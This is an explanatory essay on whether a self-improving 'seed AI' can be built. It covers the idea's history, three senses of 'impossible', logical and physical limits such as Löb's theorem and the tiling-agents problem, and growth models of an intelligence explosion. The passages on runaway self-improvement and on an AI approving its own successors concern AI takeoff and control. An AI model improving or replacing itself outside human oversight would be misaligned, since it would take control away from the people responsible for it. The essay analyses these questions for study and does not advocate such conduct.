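# Can a self-improving "seed AI" be built, and does assuming that it cannot hold research back?

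## What a seed AI is and what "impossible" can mean

A seed AI is a hypothetical program that can understand and rewrite its own design, and that its makers intend as a starting point. It may begin well below human ability. It redesigns itself, uses any gains to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it reaches some limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the term in the late 1990s. The idea is older, and it has become a practical engineering topic now that AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones.

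Nobody has built a seed AI in the full sense, and some critics think nobody can. Some supporters reply that saying so does harm, because people don't attempt what they assume to be impossible. They cite flight and nuclear energy, which experts wrongly dismissed. People in this dispute use "self-improving AI" to mean at least four different things, and "impossible" to mean three.

### From the child machine to the seed AI

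The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind directly, if they each wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, as he did, and threw nothing away. To save time, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it.

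In that scheme, the human does all of the redesigning. The child machine learns but does not change its own design, so it is a precursor to the seed AI rather than an early example. Turing came closer elsewhere in the same paper, when he answered the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs or predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and he called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

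Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above that size the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are subcritical in how they respond to ideas, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He was describing ideas that lead to more ideas, not machines that build other machines, and he classed the analogy among "recitations tending to produce belief".

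I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied the notion of an explosion to machines rather than ideas. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. In 1965 he made the argument more precise by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (passage reproduced on organism.earth). Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

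Good's definition establishes only the first step, that the machine is better than humans at designing machines. It is a separate assumption that each new machine then finds a further improvement of worthwhile size, and the famous passage contains no argument for it. The passage also doesn't explain how to build the first such machine, because it starts from one that already beats every human at everything. Elsewhere in the paper, Good guessed that the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its machine-designed successors would use.

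Yudkowsky's idea differs in its starting point. In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a half-finished design document called "Coding a Transhuman AI", one of whose alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". He defined the term clearly a year later, in a mailing-list quarrel that followed a correspondent's comparison of seed AI to the evolution of life. In a post of 24 November, Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term, and that a seed AI is one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses its new intelligence to do so again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology. Two days later, the correspondent said he had seen the phrase on a philosophy list about eight months before. Yudkowsky replied that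 he had published it earlier than that, which the 1998 document confirms, but that artificial life researchers might have coined it separately for something else.

The 1999 definition includes a stopping point, so a seed AI only needs to improve itself far enough to reach it. A proof that no program can improve itself without limit would therefore not rule out a seed AI.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, later shortened the definition to an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He cautioned that the approach yields nothing until the program has some intelligence, and he expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving in the early stages. The wiki entry *Seed AI*, by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues, is stricter, requiring the program to rewrite itself "without human intervention". The looser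 definition seems more useful, because under the strict one a system would stop being a seed AI whenever an engineer fixed a bug in it.

### Four things that people merge

Self-improvement literally means a single program rewriting itself, and much of it is mundane. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted such programs by how deep the changes go. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection, which changes how they look but doesn't make them better at anything. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, do get better at their task, but they are unlikely to turn into a fundamentally more capable method. Yampolskiy reserved the word "recursive" for a system that also gets better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

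A laboratory can improve itself by using its AI systems to help build their successors, without any program rewriting itself. Model A writes code and runs experiments, people and machines together train model B, and model A is retired unchanged. Yampolskiy called the mixed human and machine version "indirect" recursive improvement. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, draws a similar line between "hard" self-modification and "easy" successor-building. Its author argues that only the easy kind risks misalignment, in which the new AI doesn't share the old one's aims. That seems doubtful, because a program can also damage its own goals while editing itself.

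Human-level AI might do neither of these things to any great effect. *Self-improving AI* (John Storrs Hall, 2007) supposes that humans can eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another at the same level, but it does not follow that either the human or the machine could build a more capable one. Hall treated speed separately. If computers continued to get faster at the rate he assumed, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks and read an average book in one second. It would be enormously useful without having redesigned anything. The distinction between human-level AI and something beyond it also dates from the start of the seed AI idea. Yudkowsky credited his 1998 document to the futurist Max More, who had challenged the claim that the first implies the second.

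An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up until AI ability far exceeds human ability. The term describes an outcome and a pace, while the first two terms describe mechanisms. Either mechanism could lead to an explosion or stall before reaching one.

Suppose that an AI studies the code that trains it and makes that code run 10% faster, so that a training run of 110 days now takes 100. This is self-improvement by any ordinary standard. But a second round would yield nothing, because the faster code produces the same model, which has already removed all the waste it can spot. For the process to be recursive, the first gain has to make the improver better. For example, the laboratory might use the ten saved days for extra training and get a slightly better model that notices savings the first one missed.

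Even then, much depends on the size of each gain. If each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the process is recursive and never quite stops, yet the total speed-up never passes about 21%. If every round adds another 10%, ten rounds multiply the speed by about 2.6, and the total can grow without limit. Yampolskiy gave a similar illustration, using hypothetical numbers, of a program that optimises other programs. When run on its own source code, it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. Yudkowsky made the same concession about seed AI in 2002, writing that one improvement may make a second possible without making a third possible.

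### How the phrase widened in 2026

*RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) surged on social media after Anthropic published figures on how much of the company's code its Claude models write. The figures appeared in Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which used the phrase strictly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet", the company wrote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already used the phrase much more loosely a month earlier, for AI that contributes to speeding up AI research. Fortune (2026) used it to mean that models design and build the next generation "with little human intervention". In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treated RSI as a matter of degree, reporting the company's "progress toward RSI" and reserving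 "full RSI" for the highest degree.

In June, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named two versions of recursive self-improvement. The "maximalist" version is an AI smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in AI laboratories' productivity (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

All of these usages concern successors, and none requires a program to understand and rewrite itself. Recursive self-improvement is any process in which each improvement to an AI system raises the capacity to make further improvements, whether or not humans take part. A seed AI is one kind of system that people might build to start such a process. A company that reports progress toward recursive self-improvement is describing its laboratory's work, which bears only indirectly on seed AI.

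### Three senses of "impossible"

A feat is impossible in principle if logic, mathematics or physical law excludes it. Trisecting an angle is the cleanest case. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, and in 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. The proof turns geometry into algebra. With these tools one can construct only lengths that come from whole numbers through addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. For any such length, the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that it satisfies has a degree that is a power of two: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. To trisect an angle of 60° one needs the cosine of 20°, and the simplest equation for that number is

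8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

A compass and unmarked straightedge cannot trisect a 60-degree angle, because that requires constructing a length of degree three, and these tools can only construct lengths whose degree is a power of two. More money, time or ingenuity would not change this. But if the straightedge has two marks on it, a method that goes back to Archimedes can trisect any angle. An impossibility proof applies only to the task defined in its premises, not to similar tasks with different rules.

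Perpetual motion is impossible in principle because it would violate the laws of physics. A machine that did work forever without any supply of energy would violate the conservation of energy, and one that turned the heat of its surroundings into work, with nothing colder to pass heat to, would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Both laws rest on observation, so unlike Wantzel's theorem they could in theory turn out to be wrong, though this is very unlikely.

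In 1775, the Paris Academy of Sciences resolved to stop examining both trisections and perpetual motion machines, 62 years before Wantzel's proof and decades before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. Nobody had yet established either impossibility, but the academicians were right about both, and their decision saved their own time.

A crewed flight to another star breaks no law of nature, but it is impossible in practice, which means out of reach with the knowledge, money or time available. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light years away. The trip would take about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, or about 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Getting a thousand-tonne ship to the higher speed would take roughly 70% of the energy the world uses in a year, even with a perfect engine and no fuel for braking at the other end. Something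 that is impossible in practice can become possible later.

"Not by a given date" is weaker again. Someone who denies that a crew will reach Proxima Centauri by 2100 is making a forecast about effort and pace, and may happily expect an arrival in 2400. (Occasionally a date turns a practical obstacle into one of principle. Light that leaves Earth in December 2026 gets there in 2031, so no crew that leaves now can arrive by 2030.)

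People switch between these senses without noticing. Turing saw this in claims that nobody will ever make a machine do some particular thing, such as learn from experience or be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising to all machines from the ones they had seen, each of which served one narrow purpose and was useless for anything else. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, as enthusiasts often do, and conclude from "no theorem excludes it" that "we could build it".

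All three senses turn up in arguments about seed AI. The claim that no learning machine can improve itself past some fixed level is a claim of principle, and it needs an argument from logic, mathematics or physics. The complaint that nobody knows how to write such a program is about practice. Clark told Axios that, before 2029, an AI model will probably have handled the whole training of its successor. He put the odds above 60%, and someone who rejects that forecast is rejecting only a date. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky once planned to have a seed AI by 2010. Both were wrong, which is a strong reason to doubt their forecasting but only slight evidence that such a machine is impossible in either of the other two senses.

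### What a working example settles

An existence proof, in the loose sense that engineers use, is a working example that shows a thing can exist. It is the quickest way to refute a claim that something is impossible in principle. Birds are the standard example for heavier-than-air flight. Hall's example was the living cell. Engineers had never built a manufacturing system that could reproduce itself, but cells reproduce themselves, which shows that such a system is possible.

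Such an example shows that the laws of nature allow something, but not that people can copy it, what it would cost, or when they might succeed. It also shows only that things of the same kind are possible. Birds show that a body of a few kilograms can stay up by flapping its wings, but not whether an engine can carry two hundred passengers.

For human-level intelligence, the example is the human brain. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that about 750 megabytes of DNA specify a physical system that learns and reasons, so a barrier to AI would have to stop human designers from doing what DNA already does. He added that if people can build an AI and improve it to their own level, that AI should be able to master improving its own code. This is a reasonable argument that an AI could do AI research, but it does not show that the improvements would continue or get larger. It therefore does not rule out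 Hall's human-level machine, which can build its equal but nothing better.

Birds showed that flight was possible, but recursive self-improvement has no known natural example. Yudkowsky granted that the full version has no analogue "in any known process". Human culture comes closest, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed essentially the same throughout. He called this *weak* self-improvement, in which the improver stays constant while what it has produced grows, and contrasted it with the *strong* kind, in which the improver itself gets better. Hall presented a harsher reading as part of the case against unlimited self-improvement. No known mind can do it, so those who believe in such a mind have to show how it would work. It is fair to ask them for that argument, but the lack of an example is weak evidence that self-improvement is impossible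 in principle, because nature never produced a printing press either. Hall himself found the other side more convincing. He argued that the scientific community as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, and that people who can build a human-level machine can also build one that emulates that community.

Two questions remain. Can people build a seed AI, and if not, in which of the three senses is it impossible? And does assuming that a feat is impossible discourage attempts that would have succeeded?

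## Arguments that a machine cannot improve itself without limit

A proof that no machine can keep improving itself would be the strongest argument against a seed AI. Critics have drawn arguments for such a limit from animals, logic, the theory of computation and physics. Some of these arguments rest on theorems, but they are usually weakest where they apply the theorems to machines.

### Hall's case against and for

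AI researchers who reject the idea of a machine that improves itself indefinitely call it the "bootstrap fallacy". According to Hall, the label came from experience rather than a theorem, after decades in which programs meant to improve their own learning kept stalling at a low level. Hall accepted that this was true of many machines but asked whether it had to be true of every possible one. He used "universality" to mean the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

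One argument against universality compares humans with other animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but a chimpanzee will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long it tries. People might likewise be unable to build a human-level AI, since they learn quickly in childhood, in fixed phases, and then settle into a fairly static understanding of the world. The premise about chimpanzees is hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence about humans, who are the only animals that do engineering and had been working on AI for only about fifty years when Hall wrote.

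The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement among seven topics for the new field of AI, and the argument from experience is that the programs of the following decades fell short of it. Hall found that some programs learned from experience, but only within an area their makers had fixed in advance, while others were general but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Even Eurisko, which came closest to the goal, eventually stopped making progress. This is evidence about what people could do with the methods and computers of the time, and it is less convincing now. Large language models learn from examples across almost every subject that people write about, so Hall's division no longer holds, although it doesn't follow that such models can improve themselves without limit.

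Hall's third argument is that any learner fast enough to be useful has limited generality. A learner needs a bias, meaning a built-in preference for some explanations over others. For example, infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, and a learner that favored none of them couldn't predict the next number. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the learner can learn. But this argument treats the bias as fixed. People acquire new biases through experience, and a program that can rewrite its own learning rules could do the same, though it would need some bias about how to rewrite them.

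On the other side, Hall cited Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which uses every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. This method finds any regularity in the data, but no computer can run it exactly. Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations, and concluded that no theorem could limit learning machines to a fixed level. That conclusion is too strong, because better approximations need more computation, so there could still be a ceiling on what any practical machine can learn.

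Evolution is better evidence that a simple process can keep producing more capable designs long after a naive analysis would have it stall. A search through possible designs gets harder as the designs get bigger, because there are more parts to vary. By that reasoning, Hall wrote, evolution "should have run out of steam" with single-celled life. It didn't, so some technique must keep the search manageable, and perhaps programmers could copy it. However, nobody has identified the technique, and evolution had a whole planet and about four billion years.

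### From the scientific community to a machine

Hall considered his most persuasive argument to be that a machine could emulate the scientific community, whose learning has no apparent upper bound. Memory, reading speed and death limit individual scientists, but not science as a whole.

Hall's own answer to the bias argument was that individuals often have the wrong bias, but a community can try many biases until one fits. Running a large group of machines no longer seems to be the obstacle. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. But copies of a single program share the same blind spots, so they would not have the range of biases that a community of scientists has. Their makers could vary them, but nobody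 knows how much variety would be enough.

"No apparent upper bound" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because modern science is about four centuries old and its record so far would look the same even if it later reached a limit.

A bigger problem is that the argument moves from learning without limit to improving oneself without limit, which is how Hall defined universality. Under Yudkowsky's distinction, science is only weak self-improvement, because the brains that do it stay the same. Software could improve itself more easily, because a community of programs that learned how to design better programs could immediately apply what it learned to itself. But that only helps if much better designs exist and the programs can find them, and the history of human science doesn't show whether either is true.

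The argument makes it plausible that a human-level AI, given enough copies and enough variety among them, could match human science as a whole, which is far beyond any individual person. The argument doesn't establish that self-improvement can be unlimited. Hall concluded that AI systems would first have to reach the level of research scientists, and that there would have to be a community of them, so any takeoff would be slower than people feared.

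### Living cells as evidence for both sides

Hall's comparison with the self-reproducing cell goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who noticed in the late 1940s that machines make things simpler than themselves, while organisms have descendants at least as complex as they are. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his solution to the problem of how a machine could reproduce without this loss of complexity. A constructor builds whatever a tape describes. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the copier, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy of the tape, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine is complete and can reproduce in the same way. A change to the tape can pass to later generations,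 so such machines can also evolve.

Von Neumann's machine avoids an old paradox by using the same tape in two ways, once as instructions and once as something to copy. Otherwise, a machine containing a full description of itself would seem to need a description of the description, and so on forever. Programs that print their own source code use the same method. Von Neumann also thought that machines below a critical level of complexity produce only simpler machines, while above it the process could become "explosive". He never defined the level precisely.

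The mathematician Klainerman bases his doubts about self-improving AI on biology. Biologists have tried for about seventy years to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, and he thinks the goal now looks further away than before. He cites the chemist James Tour, who argues that researchers could not assemble a working cell even if they were given every molecule and genetic sequence they asked for. Components that work alone may also fail in combination. In one lipid-making experiment, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. Klainerman argues that a self-improving AI is a far more ambitious goal, because biologists can watch a living system work under a microscope, while a self-improving AI has no known counterpart in nature.

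These two uses of the cell are compatible, since self-reproduction can be possible in principle, as cells show, and still be hard in practice, as the failure to build one shows. The difficulty may carry over to AI only in part, because copying, a central problem for chemists, takes a programmer one command, and AI developers already have working systems that write code and run experiments. A closer comparison would be the 2010 experiment, listed in Klainerman's notes, in which biologists put a synthetic genome into an existing bacterial cell and the genome took control of it. His notes also list advances in 2024, 2025 and 2026, including one that combined DNA replication with the making of membrane lipids, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that the goal is receding. The warning about combining components does apply to AI, since a seed AI would need its code-writing, testing and training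 to keep working together after each change.

Klainerman has a second argument, about concepts. Present AI systems improve against objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. But natural selection had no such objective either. It rewarded survival and reproduction, and it produced brains that discovered general relativity. (Klainerman might reject this reply, because he doubts that brain processes fully explain the mind.)

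### A machine that changes itself only after a proof

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest design for a seed AI, the Gödel machine, in 2003. While working on whatever task its makers set, the machine also searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now will bring a higher expected payoff than continuing with its current one. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its current code, its surroundings and the payoff it should maximize. When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The new program may replace any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

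"Carrying on" includes continuing to look for an even better program, so the comparison covers the option of waiting. Judged by its axioms, the machine never switches when it should have waited. It also needs no separate procedure for improving the part of itself that makes improvements, because every kind of change has to pass the same test.

A Gödel machine changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and such proofs are hard to find. The search may have to go through an astronomical number of candidates, and Yampolskiy observed that this family of methods is not feasible in practice. Many useful changes may have no proof at all. A Gödel machine would not make these changes, though a programmer might make them because the new version seemed to work better.

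### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

There is also a logical obstacle, which would remain even if proofs were cheap. Suppose that T is a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". It would be convenient if T could prove □φ → φ, meaning "if T proves φ, then φ is true", for every statement φ. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this about a statement only if it already proves the statement itself. The argument is short:

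1. By a method due to Kurt Gödel, one can construct a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. Suppose that T proves ψ. T can check proofs, so it also proves □ψ. Together these give φ. So any proof of ψ yields a proof of φ.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Joining this to step 3 gives □ψ → φ, which is just what ψ amounts to. So T proves ψ.
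5. By step 2, T therefore proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". A theory that proves its own proofs trustworthy for every statement does so for this one too. It therefore proves that 0 = 1, and from that it can prove any statement.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies Löb's theorem to machines that build their own successors. Suppose a machine takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and it tries to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Checking the successor's future actions one by one would make the successor pointless, so the machine needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe. Since the successor does only what T proves safe, the machine has to prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe then it is safe. By Löb's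 theorem, it can do this only if T already proves every one of those actions safe. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* explain that proving each action safe is the work the machine was trying to delegate.

A machine can avoid the problem by approving a successor that uses a weaker theory. Adding an axiom to a theory T₀ stating that everything T₀ proves is true gives a stronger theory, T₁. A machine that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor can approve only a machine with a still weaker theory. If the first machine's theory was built by adding a hundred such axioms, one after another, the line can continue for a hundred replacements before the axioms run out. Each replacement may be faster than the last, but it can prove less.

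Later work has mostly answered this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves offered two constructions. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), these give an endless line of machines, each able to prove that it is justified in switching on the next. None falls below a strength fixed at the start, just as the sequence 1½, 1¼, 1⅛ and so on falls forever without reaching 1. The same work considers letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related technique in a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. The technique allows repeated verification of a system that replaces itself, including its replacement mechanism, while always keeping some safety property.

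Other researchers changed the logic or gave up certainty. Many standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the same obstacle once agents can reason about their own reasoning, but *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two that avoid it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents could preserve their properties from one version to the next, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of that kind in *Understanding Trust* (2025). *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly suggests that a system that reasons from heuristic arguments instead of proofs could plausibly trust itself, though nobody has yet worked out how it would operate.

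The simplest way around Löb's theorem is testing. A machine can run a proposed successor on a thousand tasks and keep it if it scores higher. It never needs to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so the theorem does not apply. Zhang and colleagues find that working self-improving systems have given up the Gödel machine's guarantee and use statistical tests instead. These tests provide less assurance, because a change can pass every test and still fail later. Proof can keep a smaller role. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that each self-modification should carry a proof about specific properties of the system, and argues that better verification tools and language models make the idea worth revisiting.

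Much of this research sought assurance that a machine's successors would be safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, published a report on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gave the motive as keeping an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests. Löb's theorem limits how certain a machine can be that its successors are safe, which is a serious problem, but it does not limit how capable they become.

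### Limits from physics and computation

Yampolskiy collected about a dozen further obstacles, some much stronger than others. The physical ones are the hardest to dispute. The speed of light, quantum mechanics and the supply of matter and energy all limit what a computer can do. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain vary widely, but most fall below 10¹⁸. No practical machine would come anywhere near Lloyd's figure, but it is more than 10³⁰ times most estimates for the brain, so the physical limits still leave room for machines much faster than the brain.

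Some tasks also leave no room for improvement. Researchers have solved checkers, and no intelligence can beat perfect play. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve certain problems both exactly and quickly in every case. For those, better answers would have to come from more hardware or from approximation.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has some given property, such as being very intelligent. A machine that searches blindly through all possible programs therefore has no perfect test for recognizing a better one. But programmers work on specific programs, and they routinely prove that a particular sorting routine always finishes, even though no algorithm can settle that question for every program. Zhang and colleagues avoid the theorem by judging a program only on what it does within a fixed number of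 steps, which a computer can always check.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. That average includes worlds without any pattern, where past results don't help predict future ones. A self-improving machine only has to do well in this world, which has many patterns.

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a limit on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself without outside input. If each version writes the next, anyone can specify version n by giving the original program and the number n. The number takes only about log₂ n bits, so the shortest description of the millionth version is at most about 20 bits longer than that of the first, plus a fixed overhead. Yampolskiy took this to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge, but the length of the shortest description is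 a poor measure of ability. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and a learning procedure, played against itself, and became far better than any human. By Mahoney's measure it hardly gained anything, because a short program run for long enough would reproduce it. The limit also no longer applies once a program takes in data from outside.

Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair, is the conjecture that understanding a mind always takes more intelligence than that mind has. A squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain, and a machine that understood itself at first might lose that ability as it became more complex. But improvement doesn't seem to require full understanding, since AI developers regularly improve neural networks whose inner workings they can't explain. Yampolskiy also argued that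 a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. However, a program can hold its own source code, as von Neumann's design showed, and Zhang and colleagues use a standard theorem of computability to construct one that simulates itself for a limited number of steps.

He also offered a proof by contradiction. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This treats what a system can do after changing as something it can do now. The same reasoning would imply that a child who can't read could never learn to. The suggestion that producing more intelligence would be like perpetual motion is also weak, since nobody has found a conservation law for intelligence.

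Two of the practical obstacles on the list deserve more weight. First, errors that don't affect performance are hard to notice and may build up over many generations until the system fails or misjudges its successors. Second, a machine has to test for abilities greater than its own. This testing is manageable when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, but it is much harder for abilities like judging which research is worth doing.

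### What finite self-revision cannot change

The most recent result comes from computability theory. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers yes-or-no questions about whole numbers, such as whether a number is prime. Let A be a fixed source of answers that a system can consult, and let C(A) be the class of questions that some program with access to A can settle for every number, with no limit on time or memory. Lu proves that a system that revises itself by computable steps, using only A, can settle only questions in C(A), even if it rewrites the procedure it uses to improve itself.

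The proof is that a single computer with access to A can run the whole process from the start, including every revision and test, and then run the resulting program. So a program in the original class could already settle whatever the improved system can settle. In particular, no amount of self-revision produces a program that decides, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do that.

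In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) read the result as ruling out the qualitative jump in capability that stories about self-improvement assume. That seems too strong. If A is empty, C(A) contains everything that any computer could work out with unlimited time and memory. A 1980s home computer with unlimited storage belongs to the same class as the best machines of 2026, so all progress in AI so far has taken place within that class. Lu states that the fixed class places "no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement", and gives the example of a program that stores more and more answers and so responds quickly to an ever wider range of questions without leaving its class.

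Information is a more practical constraint. Lu imagines a person who privately chooses yes or no, where everything the machine can observe is the same either way. The machine cannot work out the choice however much it improves itself, but a single truthful message would reveal it. Chen and colleagues report a related result by Hector Zenil that a language model trained on its own output cannot improve without bound unless it keeps receiving some outside signal or gains a way to build symbolic models. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) combines Lu's theorem with similar limits on verification and information, and treats them as an upper bound rather than as a claim that "capability cannot grow". The information limit is severe for a sealed machine that can only reread its own conclusions, but it matters much less for one that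 can run experiments, check proofs or read the news.

### Unlimited, or only far above human ability?

A seed AI doesn't need to improve forever, so the table shows whether each limit would keep a machine from far exceeding human ability.

| Limit | What it rules out | Does it rule out a system far above human ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Unlimited speed and memory | No. Brains obey the same laws and are far from the ceiling |
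| Inductive bias and "no free lunch" | A learner that is best in every conceivable world | No. Human learners have biases too |
| Löb's theorem | Proving one's own reasoning sound for every statement | No. People cannot do this either, and they still do science |
| Rice's theorem | A perfect test for every possible program | No. An imperfect test can find many improvements |
| Complexity classes | Fast exact answers to the hardest problems | No, though its lead over people may be small on those problems |
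| Mahoney's limit | Large growth in shortest description without input | No. Long computation can turn a short program into a very able one |
| Lu's theorem | Settling questions outside the starting class | No. Nobody has shown that people can settle them |
| Information limits | Learning facts that no available evidence reveals | Only if the machine is cut off from the evidence it needs |
| The Munchausen obstacle | Redesign by a mind too simple to understand itself | Possibly, if it is true. Nobody has proved it |

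If people were programs, the theorems would apply to them as much as to machines, so the theorems can't explain why progress should stop at the human level in particular. A ceiling there would have to come from something like the Munchausen obstacle or from a lack of better designs within reach, and both are open empirical questions. Such a ceiling would limit the quality of one mind's thinking, but Hall's human-level machine could still run far faster than a person and in thousands of copies.

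## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

No known theorem rules out a machine improving itself until it is far above human ability, but the process can still fade out. It speeds up only if the machine's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Suppose an AI becomes 10% better at research. Its progress speeds up if the next improvement of the same size takes 5% more research than the last one did, and slows down if it takes 30% more.

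### The growth model

Economists have a standard model of this race, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. In its AI version, A stands for software ability, which researchers usually measure as efficiency, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. L is the amount of research labor. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β),

where δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures the gain from added labor. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 29% every time A doubles.

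A laboratory with a fixed human staff therefore gets slower and slower. AI changes this because the software can do the research too. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and the formula becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though the workforce keeps getting bigger. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea of letting machines supply the labor to Ray Solomonoff, who used it in 1985.

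The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of A takes one year.

| Who does the research | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed human staff | 41% longer | 75 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.4 | 7% longer | 14 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.6 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |

In the last row, the doublings take 1 year, 0.93 years, 0.87 years and so on. Their total never exceeds about 15 years, so under the formula A becomes infinite after about 15 years. In the middle row, A never stops growing, but the first ten doublings take 14 years and the next ten take 28.

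Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. Over that range, the accelerating loop is only about twice as fast as the fading one, and both are far faster than the human staff. A loop that fades out in the mathematical sense could therefore still transform the field before it does.

### Why real systems leave the formula

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. The models must stop holding before that point, and the most familiar possible reason is a limit on how far a system can improve. Even the best possible algorithm for a given kind of chip has finite efficiency, and a system may run out of useful training data well before it reaches that limit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, expect such frictions to bend the curve into an S shape, but they don't know when.

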